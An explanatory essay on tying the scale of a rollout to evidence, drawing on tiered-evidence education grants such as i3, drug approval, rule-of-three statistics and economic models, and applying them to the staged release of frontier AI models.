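# Tying the scale of AI deployment to evidence: lessons from tiered grants and staged approval

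## What does it mean to tie the scale of a rollout to evidence?

Under staged approval, permission or money for wider use comes in steps, each conditional on evidence from earlier steps. A new medicine goes to a small group of volunteers years before it reaches pharmacies. A regulator may let a company run a handful of driverless cars before it allows a fleet. In both cases, whoever controls the rollout keeps it small while the evidence is weak and lets it grow as the evidence improves. Governments have long approved drugs this way, and since about 2010 the US government has awarded some grants for schools and social services in the same way. A newer question is whether this method could govern the release of the most capable AI models. Discussing it requires terms that fit all of these fields.

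Tiered-evidence grant programmes are the simplest form of this arrangement. They give small awards to untested ideas and larger ones to ideas with stronger evidence. *Tiered Evidence Grants* (2016), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, covered five such programmes that together had awarded about $4.1 billion between fiscal years 2010 and 2015. Three of the five used three tiers: the lowest paid for testing a promising practice, the middle for trying it in new places or on more people, and the top for expanding it widely.

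One of them was the Investing in Innovation Fund (i3), which the US Department of Education ran for school programmes. The table shows i3's evidence rules, which GAO reprinted, alongside its award sizes. The award sizes come from *Federal Evidence-Based Innovation Programs* (2015), a fact sheet from Results for America, a group that promotes this kind of spending.

| i3 tier | Evidence an applicant needed (2015 rules) | Size of award | Awards, 2010 to 2015 |
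|---|---|---|---|
| Development | One study, at minimum a correlational one with statistical controls, linking part of the programme to a relevant outcome | Up to $3–5 million | 98 |
| Validation | One study that fully met the department's standards, or one large multi-site study that met them with reservations | Up to $12 million | 39 |
| Scale-up | One large multi-site study that fully met the standards, or two that met them with reservations | Up to $20–50 million | 6 |

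Every i3 grantee also had to hire an independent evaluator, so that evidence from a project in the lowest tier could later support an application for a higher one. Gathering that evidence takes years. By October 2015, final impact evaluations had appeared for nine of the 143 projects.

### The parts of a staged system

Any system that ties scale to evidence needs five parts: a measure of exposure, a limit at each stage, an evidence requirement at each gate, someone to judge whether the requirement is met, and a consequence for failing.

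Exposure means how many people, uses or systems a product can affect at a given stage. i3 in effect measured it in dollars, which is convenient but imprecise, because a million dollars of text-message reminders reaches far more families than a million dollars of tutoring. Counting customers is imprecise too. OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*), but a single partner that runs the model across a payment network could expose millions of people to its mistakes. A developer can also limit what the product is used for instead of how many customers have it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who draft AI safety standards, includes the option of confining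 customers to a predefined set of purposes.

A stage is one step of a rollout, with a limit on exposure. A gate is the decision point between two stages, where someone judges the evidence against a stated requirement. The requirement needs to be public, or at least written down, beforehand, because someone who sets it after seeing the results can make it low enough for any result to pass.

Who judges the evidence varies, even within one government. For i3, the Education Department's What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews research, checked the studies that applicants cited. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) instead reviewed the evidence in advance and gave applicants a list of approved programmes, which included 44 for preventing teenage pregnancy by July 2016. Problems arise when the judge benefits from giving approval. HHS grantees pay fees to the developers who own these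 programmes, and the developers had a say over any changes. HHS officials told GAO that the developers had an incentive to approve changes because grantees would then be more likely to use their programmes again. For its home-visiting grants, HHS began to require its own approval of changes as well as the developer's.

The consequence of failing a gate can be mild, such as staying at the current stage until better evidence arrives, or severe, such as withdrawal of the product. Either way, the judge needs enough power to impose it.

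### Paying, permitting and deciding for oneself

A funder controls a programme's scale by deciding whether to pay for its expansion. When the Education Department turned down an application for a scale-up grant, schools could still legally buy the programme, and a foundation could still finance its growth. Refusal slows growth only where growth depends on the funder's money, so a grant-maker can do almost nothing to limit a commercial product that earns more as it spreads.

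A licensing authority controls scale by deciding whether to permit it. A company that sells a new drug without approval breaks the law, even if it has ample private funding. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar approval process for AI, called "release gate regulation". Regulators could authorise the deployment of high-risk models based on independent tests. If the tests did not show acceptable safety, regulators could require more testing, more safeguards or further training. A regulator has much more power than a funder and can do much more damage by using it badly, because a mistaken refusal keeps a useful product from everyone.

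A developer can also set a gate for itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had at the time. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below certain danger thresholds, or if they had crossed a threshold and the company had put stricter safeguards in place. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and shared it with the board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before going ahead. This is a real gate with a written requirement, but the people who decide whether a model passes also run the company releasing it, and the company can rewrite its own policy. A voluntary gate also doesn't bind competitors. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that when several developers have similar models, one unrestricted release is enough to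 give malicious users what the other developers are withholding.

Events in the United States in 2026 do not fit neatly under any one of these powers. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain highly capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out using the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Yet within two weeks of the signing, Anthropic had taken two new models offline to comply with a government directive. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. Conner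 (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, which seems fair because a request is hard to decline when it comes from a government that has just forced a competitor's models offline.

The order is also incomplete as a staged system. It has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, and it sets a period for review, but it sets no standard for passing and no consequence for failing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that coverage gaps could open if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to identify the risks. The framework that the administration finalised in August may address some of these problems. However, the administration had not published the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains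 hidden* (2026), and still had not by mid-October, according to Conner.

### What counts as evidence

A randomised trial assigns people or sites by chance to receive an intervention or not, so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to it. If the groups are large enough, they will be about even in everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. In a quasi-experiment, evaluators choose the comparison group themselves, picking unserved people who resemble the served ones on variables related to the outcome. This is often the only feasible design, but the groups may still differ in ways the evaluators could not match. For example, parents who sign a child up for tutoring may also help more with homework, and an evaluator who has no data on that help will mistake some of its effect for an effect of the tutoring.

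The i3 rules in the table let applicants make up for weaker evidence with more of it. For a validation grant, they could submit either one rigorous trial of any size or one large, multi-site quasi-experiment. For a scale-up grant, a single quasi-experiment was not enough, however large. A validation grant also required a study whose sample overlapped with the populations or the settings in the proposal, and a scale-up grant required overlap with both.

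Trials and quasi-experiments of ordinary size are poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose a product seriously injures one user in 10,000. Researchers who follow 500 users have about a 5% chance of seeing any cases, while a million users would have about a hundred. Monitoring after release, the systematic collection of data on a product in ordinary use, can reveal such harms, and a staged system can use the findings at its next gate. In AI, monitoring can also reveal unexpected abilities. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of a language model that proves unexpectedly good at producing convincing medical advice, although nobody built it for that or checked the advice for accuracy.

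### The terms used for AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model may translate a contract, write software and answer a chemistry question, so there is no single outcome, like a reading score, by which to judge it.

Developers commonly keep such a model on their own servers and let customers send it requests over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to demonstrated safety, notes that the operator can then monitor use, slow it down, revoke access, patch the model or retire it. A limited release, which gives access only to selected users, relies on these controls.

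Open weights are the opposite case, because once a developer publishes a model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall the copies. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the model, remove its safeguards, merge it with another or build it into software that acts on its own. The resulting versions may behave quite differently from the original that evaluators tested. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a cautious route in which a developer offers hosted access first and publishes the weights later, if confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. In a staged system, open weights can only be the last stage, because nobody can reduce exposure afterwards. They also affect the gates on other models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, which suggests that restricting a hosted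 model keeps its abilities scarce only for months.

In AI, an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can prevent it from doing. The *International AI Safety Report* cites tests of the last kind in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. Grant-makers use the word to mean a study of whether a programme improved people's lives. Most AI evaluations instead examine the model itself, often before any outsider has used it, so a good result on one kind of evaluation doesn't prove there would be a good result on the other.

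A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It gives a reviewer one document to accept or reject instead of many separate test scores. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes growing interest in using safety cases to justify deployment, but leaves open whether they suit a technology that changes so quickly.

### More users, or a more capable system

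A developer can widen a rollout by letting more people use the same system. It can also release a more capable system, perhaps to the same customers. Staged approval works most naturally when the product doesn't change, because each stage then adds evidence about the same system that advances to the next.

Even social programmes can change after they are tested. One HHS grantee told GAO about a teenage pregnancy programme that researchers had studied in the 1990s. The grantee updated its information on HIV, rewrote its scenarios, added basic material for younger pupils and moved it from weekends to the school day. These changes sound sensible, but the original results came from the original programme. Agency officials described a trade-off between delivering a programme as designed and adjusting it to new circumstances. If the changes damage its core components, the old results may no longer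 predict the new ones. HHS was also testing whether success in one study would carry over to other places and groups. It took three programmes that had each succeeded in a single study and ran them at nine sites with different settings and populations.

Replacing one AI model with a more capable one is a far bigger change than these. Larger models sometimes have abilities that smaller models trained in a similar way lacked, which Gipiškis and colleagues call emergent capabilities. A year of harmless use of the older model cannot show that people will not misuse an ability it never had. The record still has some value, because the developer's monitoring and its knowledge of its customers carry over. One answer, in the Anthropic policy quoted above, was to test a new model against the company's capability thresholds and keep the existing safeguards if the model fell well short of them. This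 check on whether the old precautions still suffice is only as reliable as the evaluations it uses.

Many changes fall between these cases. ChatGPT, for instance, has combined a model with a separate content filter. A developer who replaces the filter, or connects the model to users' email, has a system that nobody has tested, even though the model is unchanged. Anyone who designs staged approval for AI therefore has to specify which changes require a product to be approved again, and who decides whether a given change is one of them.

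## Why should stronger evidence permit wider use?

Suppose a regulator thinks a new product has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being bad. If everyone gets it, a good product will bring benefits worth $100 million and a bad one will do $200 million of damage. Approving it outright has an expected value of minus $20 million, so a regulator who can only say yes or no should say no, even though the product is more likely good than bad. A small first stage gives the regulator a better choice. If 1% of the eventual users try the product, the expected loss at that stage is only $0.2 million. If their experience shows which kind of product it is, the regulator can approve a good one and stop a bad one, and the plan has an expected value of nearly $60 million.

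Economists call this gain the value of information. It is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by choosing after seeing a result instead of before. The information doesn't have to be perfect, since a first stage that exposed only 80% of bad products would still leave the plan worth about $44 million. But the result has to be able to change the decision. If the regulator would approve the product whatever the first stage showed, the information from that stage is worth nothing.

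All of this depends on being able to stop. If the first users could copy the product and pass it on to everyone else, the small stage would amount to full release, with its expected loss of $20 million. Waiting also does harm when the product is good, because people who would have benefited go without it in the meantime. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in 1945 when to stop gathering evidence. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) describes his solution as a pair of standards. The decision-maker approves once the probability that the product is good reaches the upper standard, rejects once it falls to the lower one, and continues the research in between.

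### What a clean record permits

Early evidence about harm is often just that nothing has gone wrong yet. By the rule of three, if n independent uses have all passed without harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained the rule to surgeons, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If each use causes harm with probability p, the chance that all n pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one harm more than 95% of the time. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, that value is about 3/n.

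Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a patient who died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. Yet the true rate could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 based on one series and 12 in 100 based on another.

The same bound limits the size of the next stage. If the harm rate could be as high as 3/n, then m further uses could bring up to 3m/n expected harms. A thousand clean uses put the bound at 0.3%, so the next 10,000 uses could still bring 30 expected harms. A regulator might accept 30 rashes but not 30 deaths. If 3 expected harms are tolerable, the next stage can be as large as the last. If the harm is so severe that only 0.01 is tolerable, a clean record cannot justify growth on its own, because m can be at most n/300 and a thousand clean uses would permit only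 three more.

Thirty is an upper bound, and the best guess is lower. An analyst who began by treating every harm rate as equally likely would expect about 10 harms in those 10,000 uses. One who began with the Jeffreys prior, another common "uninformative" assumption, would expect about 5. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns about such conflicts and recommends using everything known about the product instead. It also warns that a deliberately cautious 95% bound can backfire when used in a further decision. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining bounds compounds their pessimism. If none of ten kinds of harm has occurred in n uses, adding the ten separate bounds gives 30/n, but the bound on the total is still 3/n because no harm of any kind has occurred.

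If a clean record can't support growth by itself, in practice the remaining support comes from the confidence people had before the first use, based on the design, laboratory tests and experience with similar systems. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out how to combine this confidence with a clean record, using self-driving vehicles as their example. They consider an assessor who starts with some probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. They assume the worst about everything else the assessor might believe, and calculate how much further operation a clean record supports. The table gives some of their results.

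| Further operation, as a multiple of past clean operation | Prior confidence needed to be 95% sure of no mishap | Prior confidence needed to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

With little prior confidence, the next stage has to be a small fraction of the last, much as under the rule of three. An assessor who wants to be 95% sure of the next stage can make it as large as the last with 82% prior confidence, five times as large with 92%, and a hundred times as large with about 95%. The clean record therefore adds most when the next stage is modest, and almost nothing when it is a hundred times as large, because the assessor must already have been about 95% sure before the trial began.

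Confidence based on prior analysis can also be misplaced. In slides for a June 2025 workshop, Strigini (2025) considered a safety argument that the chance of a mishap is one in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the real figure is one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. Safe operation under strict monitoring reduces that doubt, so there is reason to expand in steps even when the safety analysis looks excellent.

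Aviation arguably already ties wider use to stronger evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, while test flights before certification might number about a thousand. Together with evidence from the aircraft's design, a thousand test flights can support the first six months of service by a small fleet, though they can't show that the aircraft type will be safe for its whole life. Those six months of service then support the next six with a larger fleet.

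But a growing fleet uses up its safety margin faster. Bishop and colleagues found that, in the five-times case, a clean year supports five more years with a fixed number of vehicles but less than a year and a half if the manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years before production starts at ten a month, and the period covered falls to 10 months. Producing three a month for the first year keeps the period from falling below 15.4 months. A regulator can therefore limit the risk by controlling how fast a stage grows as well as how large it gets.

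Evidence also loses value when conditions change. In a numerical example for self-driving vehicles, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) found that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one setting could replace only about 120 in another, even though the new setting had fewer adverse scenarios. Changes to the product raise the same problem. Some methods apply a failure-free record from before a software update to the new version. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), one line of this work assumes that the update was an improvement, which is often what a regulator wants to find out.

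### Gates as filters

A gate also has to separate products that work from those that don't. Suppose 15 of 100 ideas work, and a funder tests each of the 100 in a randomised trial with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 2.5% chance of passing an idea that does nothing. About 12 of the 15 good ideas pass, and about 2 of the 85 others. The share of ideas that work rises from 15% before the gate to about 85% after it, so the funder can reasonably spend far more on each idea that passes. A second trial would remove nearly all the remaining ideas that don't work, but it would also remove two or three more good ones.

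These numbers depend heavily on how many of the starting ideas work. If only 2 of the 100 do, the same trials pass one or two good ideas and two or three bad ones. The numbers also depend on the size of the trials. Small trials can easily have only 30% power, in which case only four or five of the original 15 good ideas pass, along with the same two bad ones.

Repeated attempts also weaken the gate. If the developer of every idea could run five trials and submit only the best, about 10 of the 85 useless ideas would pass. To prevent this, a judge needs to see every trial, including the failures.

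### Where the arithmetic fails

Expected harm is a poor guide when a single event can end the process. If one release causes an irreversible disaster, there is no later stage at which to use the evidence from the first. The rule of three still gives an upper bound on the expected number of harms, but the tolerable number is so small that no feasible trial could show that the risk is below it.

The rule also assumes that uses are independent, which copies of the same software are not. If 10,000 devices each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, about a hundred will fail, and the maker will soon know the rate. If they instead share a flaw that has a 1% chance each year of disabling all of them at once, the expected number of failures is the same, but in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens. A year without failures across all 10,000 devices therefore counts as only one trial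 of the shared flaw. Bishop and colleagues recall that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, despite expensive development and checking. An AI model that serves millions of customers from one set of parameters also exposes them all to the same flaws, so a thousand conversations about similar tasks give an evaluator much less evidence than a thousand independent trials would.

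A product's harm rate can also change when someone is trying to cause the harm. Twenty vetted companies may use a model for months without incident because none of them wants to misuse it. Attackers look for gaps, and one who finds a method that works can repeat and publish it, so the earlier rate no longer predicts how often harm will occur.

Some harms appear only at scale, for two reasons. The first is volume. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in service process billions a day. A request that a model nearly always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in many thousands of tries. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each test query, measured how the highest probabilities rose as they added queries, and extrapolated to larger numbers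 of queries. In tests that sought instructions for making dangerous substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

The method of Jones and colleagues is useful for looking beyond the current stage, but only if later queries resemble earlier ones. They studied attackers who do not adapt. The method can help a developer decide whether to give the same kind of customer more access, but it is much less informative about opening a model to the public.

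Second, wide use can itself create harm. One investment fund that follows an AI system's advice has little effect on the market, but if most funds follow it, they may all sell on the same afternoon. A trial with one fund would not show this, even if it ran for years. Benefits can also shrink when a programme grows.

### How fast should a risky technology spread?

Economists have begun to model these choices for AI, and they disagree mainly about how people learn whether the technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn this as time passes. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage grows with the technology's power, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without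 a disaster is evidence that one is less likely.

They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and speeding up once society is fairly confident that no disaster is coming. In their example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot return to the old one, and the damage in each sector is one to five times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of a future one has fallen only to about 8%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%.

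Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. Such a technology would do more damage in a disaster, and its largest benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. They stress how uncertain the inputs are, so the 40 and 60 years are better read as an illustration than as a timetable.

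Private firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax can correct this if it differs by sector. Where such a tax isn't practical, the regulator can allow the technology in low-risk sectors and ban it from the most dangerous ones until the risk of disaster has fallen far enough. This "sandbox" is better than leaving firms alone whenever the regulator has some idea of which sectors are dangerous.

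But in this model, a society that used the technology nowhere would learn just as quickly as one that used it everywhere. The model therefore supports a slow rollout, but not the idea that a small stage provides information. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms are discovered only through use, with a probability proportional to the share of the economy using AI. Under that assumption, if society can reverse adoption, the best choice is to adopt everywhere or not at all, because adopting halfway halves the chance of discovering a harm.

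The prospect of learning can justify adopting AI even when its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. Suppose AI, if harmful, does three times as much damage as it brings benefit. If society ignores the value of learning, it should adopt AI only when the chance of harm is below one third. If it includes that value and barely discounts the future, the payoffs in Gans's model justify adoption up to a chance of nearly one half. If adoption is irreversible, society should be more cautious, and at some intermediate levels of risk the best first step is partial adoption.

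*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) comes closest to modelling staged approval. In its model, a single developer can release an AI system to everyone or test it first on a limited number of users. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator about harm to others, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic. If uncertainty is low, immediate release is best. If uncertainty is high, the regulator should require a limited test and then either approve the system or withdraw it. The right size for the test depends on the expected gains from a better-informed decision later, divided by the expected harm from exposing one more user now.

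In this model, the two-step rule does as well as a perfectly informed planner could, while ordinary taxes and liability do not. A developer who thinks a harm is nearly impossible won't hold back for fear of paying for it. A tax could correct for this optimism only if the regulator knew its extent, and developers would overstate their worry to reduce their tax. In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded that neither approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient, and that testing combined with liability came close to the optimum. The change shows that such rankings of policies depend on the assumptions. Both versions also rely heavily on the regulator, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that dominant firms may shape regulation to suit themselves.

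A small test makes sense in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, whereas Gans recommends all or nothing, because they assume that the first few users are the most informative. In one version of their formula, testing on 1% of the users needed for certainty gives a 10% chance of learning the answer, while in Gans's model 1% of adoption gives a 1% chance. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the harm. If a chatbot often gives bad medical advice, the first thousand users will probably reveal it. A harm that affects one user in a million will come to light roughly in proportion to use, so a small stage limits the damage but reveals very little about the harm.

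Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning through both use and time. They look for a rule that does best in the worst case, whatever the firm privately knows and however much it undervalues harm to others. A cap on scale that moves as evidence arrives meets this test. It is also the only such rule that a regulator would still want to follow later without having committed to it in advance. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), arrived at a fixed tax combined with a hard quota on experimentation. In the newer model, some side effects appear only after enough time has passed. A one-month drug trial cannot show effects that take five years to appear, even with 100,000 patients, so a stage may need a minimum length as well as a minimum number of users.

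The two models reach different conclusions about irreversible technology because they make different assumptions about what cannot be undone. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the initial release settles everything, so irreversibility reduces staged approval to a single yes-or-no decision. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, each increase in scale is permanent but the next is still a choice, and irreversibility is the reason to go slowly. Publishing an AI model's weights looks like the first case, and giving a permanent implant to a thousand patients looks like the second.

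### Who pays for the evidence?

So far the evidence has come mostly as a by-product of use. In drug regulation, companies pay for trials and regulators judge the results, and Henry and Ottaviani show that this division affects how much evidence companies produce. In their model, a company profits from approval whether or not its product is good. It pays for research as it goes and can stop at any time. The model assumes that research harms nobody and that approval is final, so it describes a single approval decision rather than a series of stages.

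A regulator that can always ask for more evidence will ask for too much, because it doesn't pay for the research. Companies anticipate this and abandon some promising products early. Henry and Ottaviani compare this arrangement to US drug regulation after 1938, when companies first had to submit safety data and the Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to demand more. If the regulator instead commits to a standard before research starts, as they suggest it could after 1962, it does best to choose a somewhat more lenient one. Companies then continue their research for longer, and both sides are better off. Fixing a gate's requirement beforehand therefore has a second benefit, besides preventing the judge from lowering it to suit the results.

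If research were free and delay did no harm, a regulator that committed in advance to an approval standard would always decide correctly, while companies that chose when to stop their research would get too many bad products approved. When research is costly enough, the regulator's standard tends to cause so many good products to be abandoned or delayed that society does better by letting companies choose when to stop and seek approval. A regulator that considers research costs as well as patients' welfare may sometimes prefer to commit to a stricter standard, so that companies don't put people through long trials of drugs that were unlikely to work.

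## How do tiered-evidence grants work in education, and what did they find?

A drug company can hope to recover the cost of a trial once regulators approve the drug, but a school district that tests a new way of teaching fractions usually can't, because it has nothing to sell. The Investing in Innovation Fund (i3) addressed this by making an independent evaluation a condition of every grant. The US Department of Education made 172 grants between 2010 and 2016, worth $1.4 billion in total. Goodson, McCormick and colleagues (2024), in *Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund*, reviewed the 148 evaluations complete by August 2021. Their study, which the department commissioned, is the main evidence on whether the tiers worked.

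### Three tiers of money

The evidence rules changed over the years. The table gives the first round's rules and award limits, from the U.S. Department of Education's *Investing in Innovation Fund* (2010), and the number of grants Goodson and colleagues counted over the whole programme.

| i3 tier | Prior evidence needed (2010 rules) | Maximum award (2010) | Grants, 2010 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
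| Development | A reasonable hypothesis, and promising results from an earlier attempt on a limited scale | $5 million | 115 |
| Validation | "Moderate" evidence, such as one sound but small trial or quasi-experiment, or a correlational study with strong statistical controls | $30 million | 46 |
| Scale-up | "Strong" evidence, such as one large multi-site randomised trial, or at least two sound trials or quasi-experiments | $50 million | 11 |

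In 2010, a correlational study with good controls could qualify an applicant for up to $30 million. By 2015 the department had tightened these rules, and such a study was enough only for a Development grant.

Applicants needed good evidence to be eligible for a grant, but that was not enough to win one. They chose one tier for each project, and the department would not fund a project whose evidence fell short of that tier's definition. Peer reviewers then compared the eligible applications. Applicants also had to serve high-need pupils, such as those living in poverty or far behind in their studies, and estimate how many they would reach. In the two upper tiers, they had to show that they had the staff and finances to reach that many. Unless the department made an exception, applicants also had to raise private money or in-kind donations worth at least 20% of the grant.

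### One success in four

Goodson and colleagues counted a strategy as successful if its evaluation found at least one statistically significant benefit for students and no significant harm, after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. By this measure, 39 of the 148 strategies (26%) succeeded.

The other 74% include strategies that nobody tested well enough to judge. Of the 148 evaluations, 112 (76%) met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse. Of those, 37 earned the top rating, reserved for well-run randomised trials, and 75 earned the second, which covers sound quasi-experiments and randomised trials with problems such as losing too many participants. Among the 111 evaluations that met the standards for at least one student outcome, 35% found a benefit and no harm.

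Some of the benefits were large by the standards of education research. The evaluations found 48 significant benefits across English, mathematics, science and educational attainment, 19 of which exceeded 0.20 standard deviations. A gain of 0.20 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

Poor delivery doesn't explain most of the failures. Grantees delivered 101 of the 148 strategies adequately, but at least 62 of those produced no clear success. A lack of significant results doesn't prove that a strategy was useless, though. Ten evaluations found effects larger than 0.20, in either direction, that weren't statistically significant, eight of them positive and four negative. The comparison schools were also running their usual programmes, so a new strategy had to work better than those.

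Goodson and colleagues also looked for features that successful strategies shared, but none clearly predicted success. Patterns were hard to detect because there were few grants and many combinations of activities. Most grantees combined several: 80% trained teachers, 53% introduced a new curriculum and 30% provided coaching. A funder therefore has little basis for skipping an evaluation just because a new programme resembles one that worked.

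### What the gap between tiers shows

| i3 tier | Completed evaluations | Successful strategies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 99 | 15 | 15% |
| Validation | 40 | 19 | 48% |
| Scale-up | 9 | 5 | 56% |

Strategies with good prior evidence succeeded about three times as often as new ones. This gap is some evidence that requiring prior evidence helped the department select better strategies, since the rates should have been closer together if the earlier studies had been uninformative. The difference between the two upper tiers means very little because there were only nine Scale-up evaluations. One fewer success would have lowered the Scale-up rate to 44%, below the rate for Validation.

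The department did not assign strategies to tiers at random, though, and grantees in the upper tiers had other advantages. They had larger budgets and had already shown they could manage big projects. Many Development grantees were running their strategy in several places for the first time, and 36 of them did not carry it out as planned. A larger grant also pays for a larger trial, which is more likely to detect an effect of a given size.

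Part of the gap also comes from evaluation quality, since nearly all the evaluations that failed the Clearinghouse's standards were of Development grants. Excluding evaluations without a usable result for students raises the Development rate to about 22% and the combined rate for the upper tiers to about 55%, which makes the gap proportionally smaller but still large.

The upper tiers' record is also disappointing, because 25 of their 49 strategies did not clearly repeat their earlier success. Any estimate of how many worked depends on how likely the evaluations were to detect a real benefit. If each evaluation had an 80% chance of detecting one and a 2.5% chance of reporting one that didn't exist, the 49% success rate would mean that about 60% of the strategies worked. If the chance of detecting a real benefit was only 50%, nearly all of them could have worked. The first assumption seems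 more realistic for large, well-funded evaluations, but the success rate alone can't show which is right. i3 found these weaker results because it required a new evaluation at every tier. A funder that stopped evaluating after the first good result would have assumed that all 49 strategies were effective.

The Scale-up evaluations provide limited evidence about large-scale use. Most Scale-up grantees reached their target number of students, but about two-thirds of them left a fairly large number of participating schools, teachers or students out of the evaluation, often without explaining how or why. If the programme went badly in the missing schools, the results are too favourable. Goodson and colleagues also found little reporting on which methods of expansion had worked.

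This is a serious gap, because most of the money went into expansion. Validation and Scale-up grants together took $1.041 billion of the $1.428 billion, although they were only a third of all grants. (One line of the study says half, but its own counts give 57 of 172.)

### Moving up a tier

A Development or Validation grantee with a good result could apply for a larger grant in the next tier. Of the 34 grantees in these two tiers whose strategies succeeded, 38% (about 13) went on to win one, either from i3 or from the programme that replaced it. The others may have lost a later competition, found money elsewhere or never applied.

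Timing was one obstacle, because i3 grants ran for three to five years and the department made its last awards in 2016. Most early grantees had hardly any time to use their results within the same programme. Most upper-tier grants must therefore have gone to organisations that already had evidence from elsewhere, which the rules allowed.

Money was another obstacle. The first round was exceptionally large, with about $644 million available. The U.S. Department of Education's *Investing in Innovation Fund (i3)* awards page lists 49 grants for 2010 and 23 for 2011. The department also chose new priority topics each year, so a successful grantee might have had to wait for a competition that covered its subject.

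A regulator can approve every drug that meets its standard, but a grant funder with a fixed budget has to turn down some applicants whose evidence is good enough. i3 gave successful grantees a reason to produce rigorous evidence, because they could not move up to a larger grant without it, but it did not promise them that grant.

### Why the evaluations could be believed

i3 grantees hired and paid their own evaluators, which created an obvious conflict of interest. An evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to please the client, and the client wants a good result. The department dealt with this partly by keeping grantees away from the data. In 139 of the 148 projects, neither the organisation running the strategy nor its developer collected or analysed the outcome data.

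That leaves the evaluator free to choose which results to report. A study that measures reading, mathematics, attendance and behaviour in six grades offers many chances to find something positive, and an evaluator who finds nothing may not publish. Preregistration makes both harder, because the evaluator publishes a plan before seeing the results, stating which outcomes to test and how, and anyone can later compare the report with the plan. All but one of the i3 evaluators preregistered. The department also required grantees to make their findings widely available, and reviewers who did not work for the grantee judged the quality of each study against a published standard.

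The results suggest that these precautions worked. Of the 111 evaluations that met the standards for a student outcome, 72 did not find a clear success. If evaluators had been telling the grantees who paid them what they wanted to hear, more of the evaluations would probably have found one.

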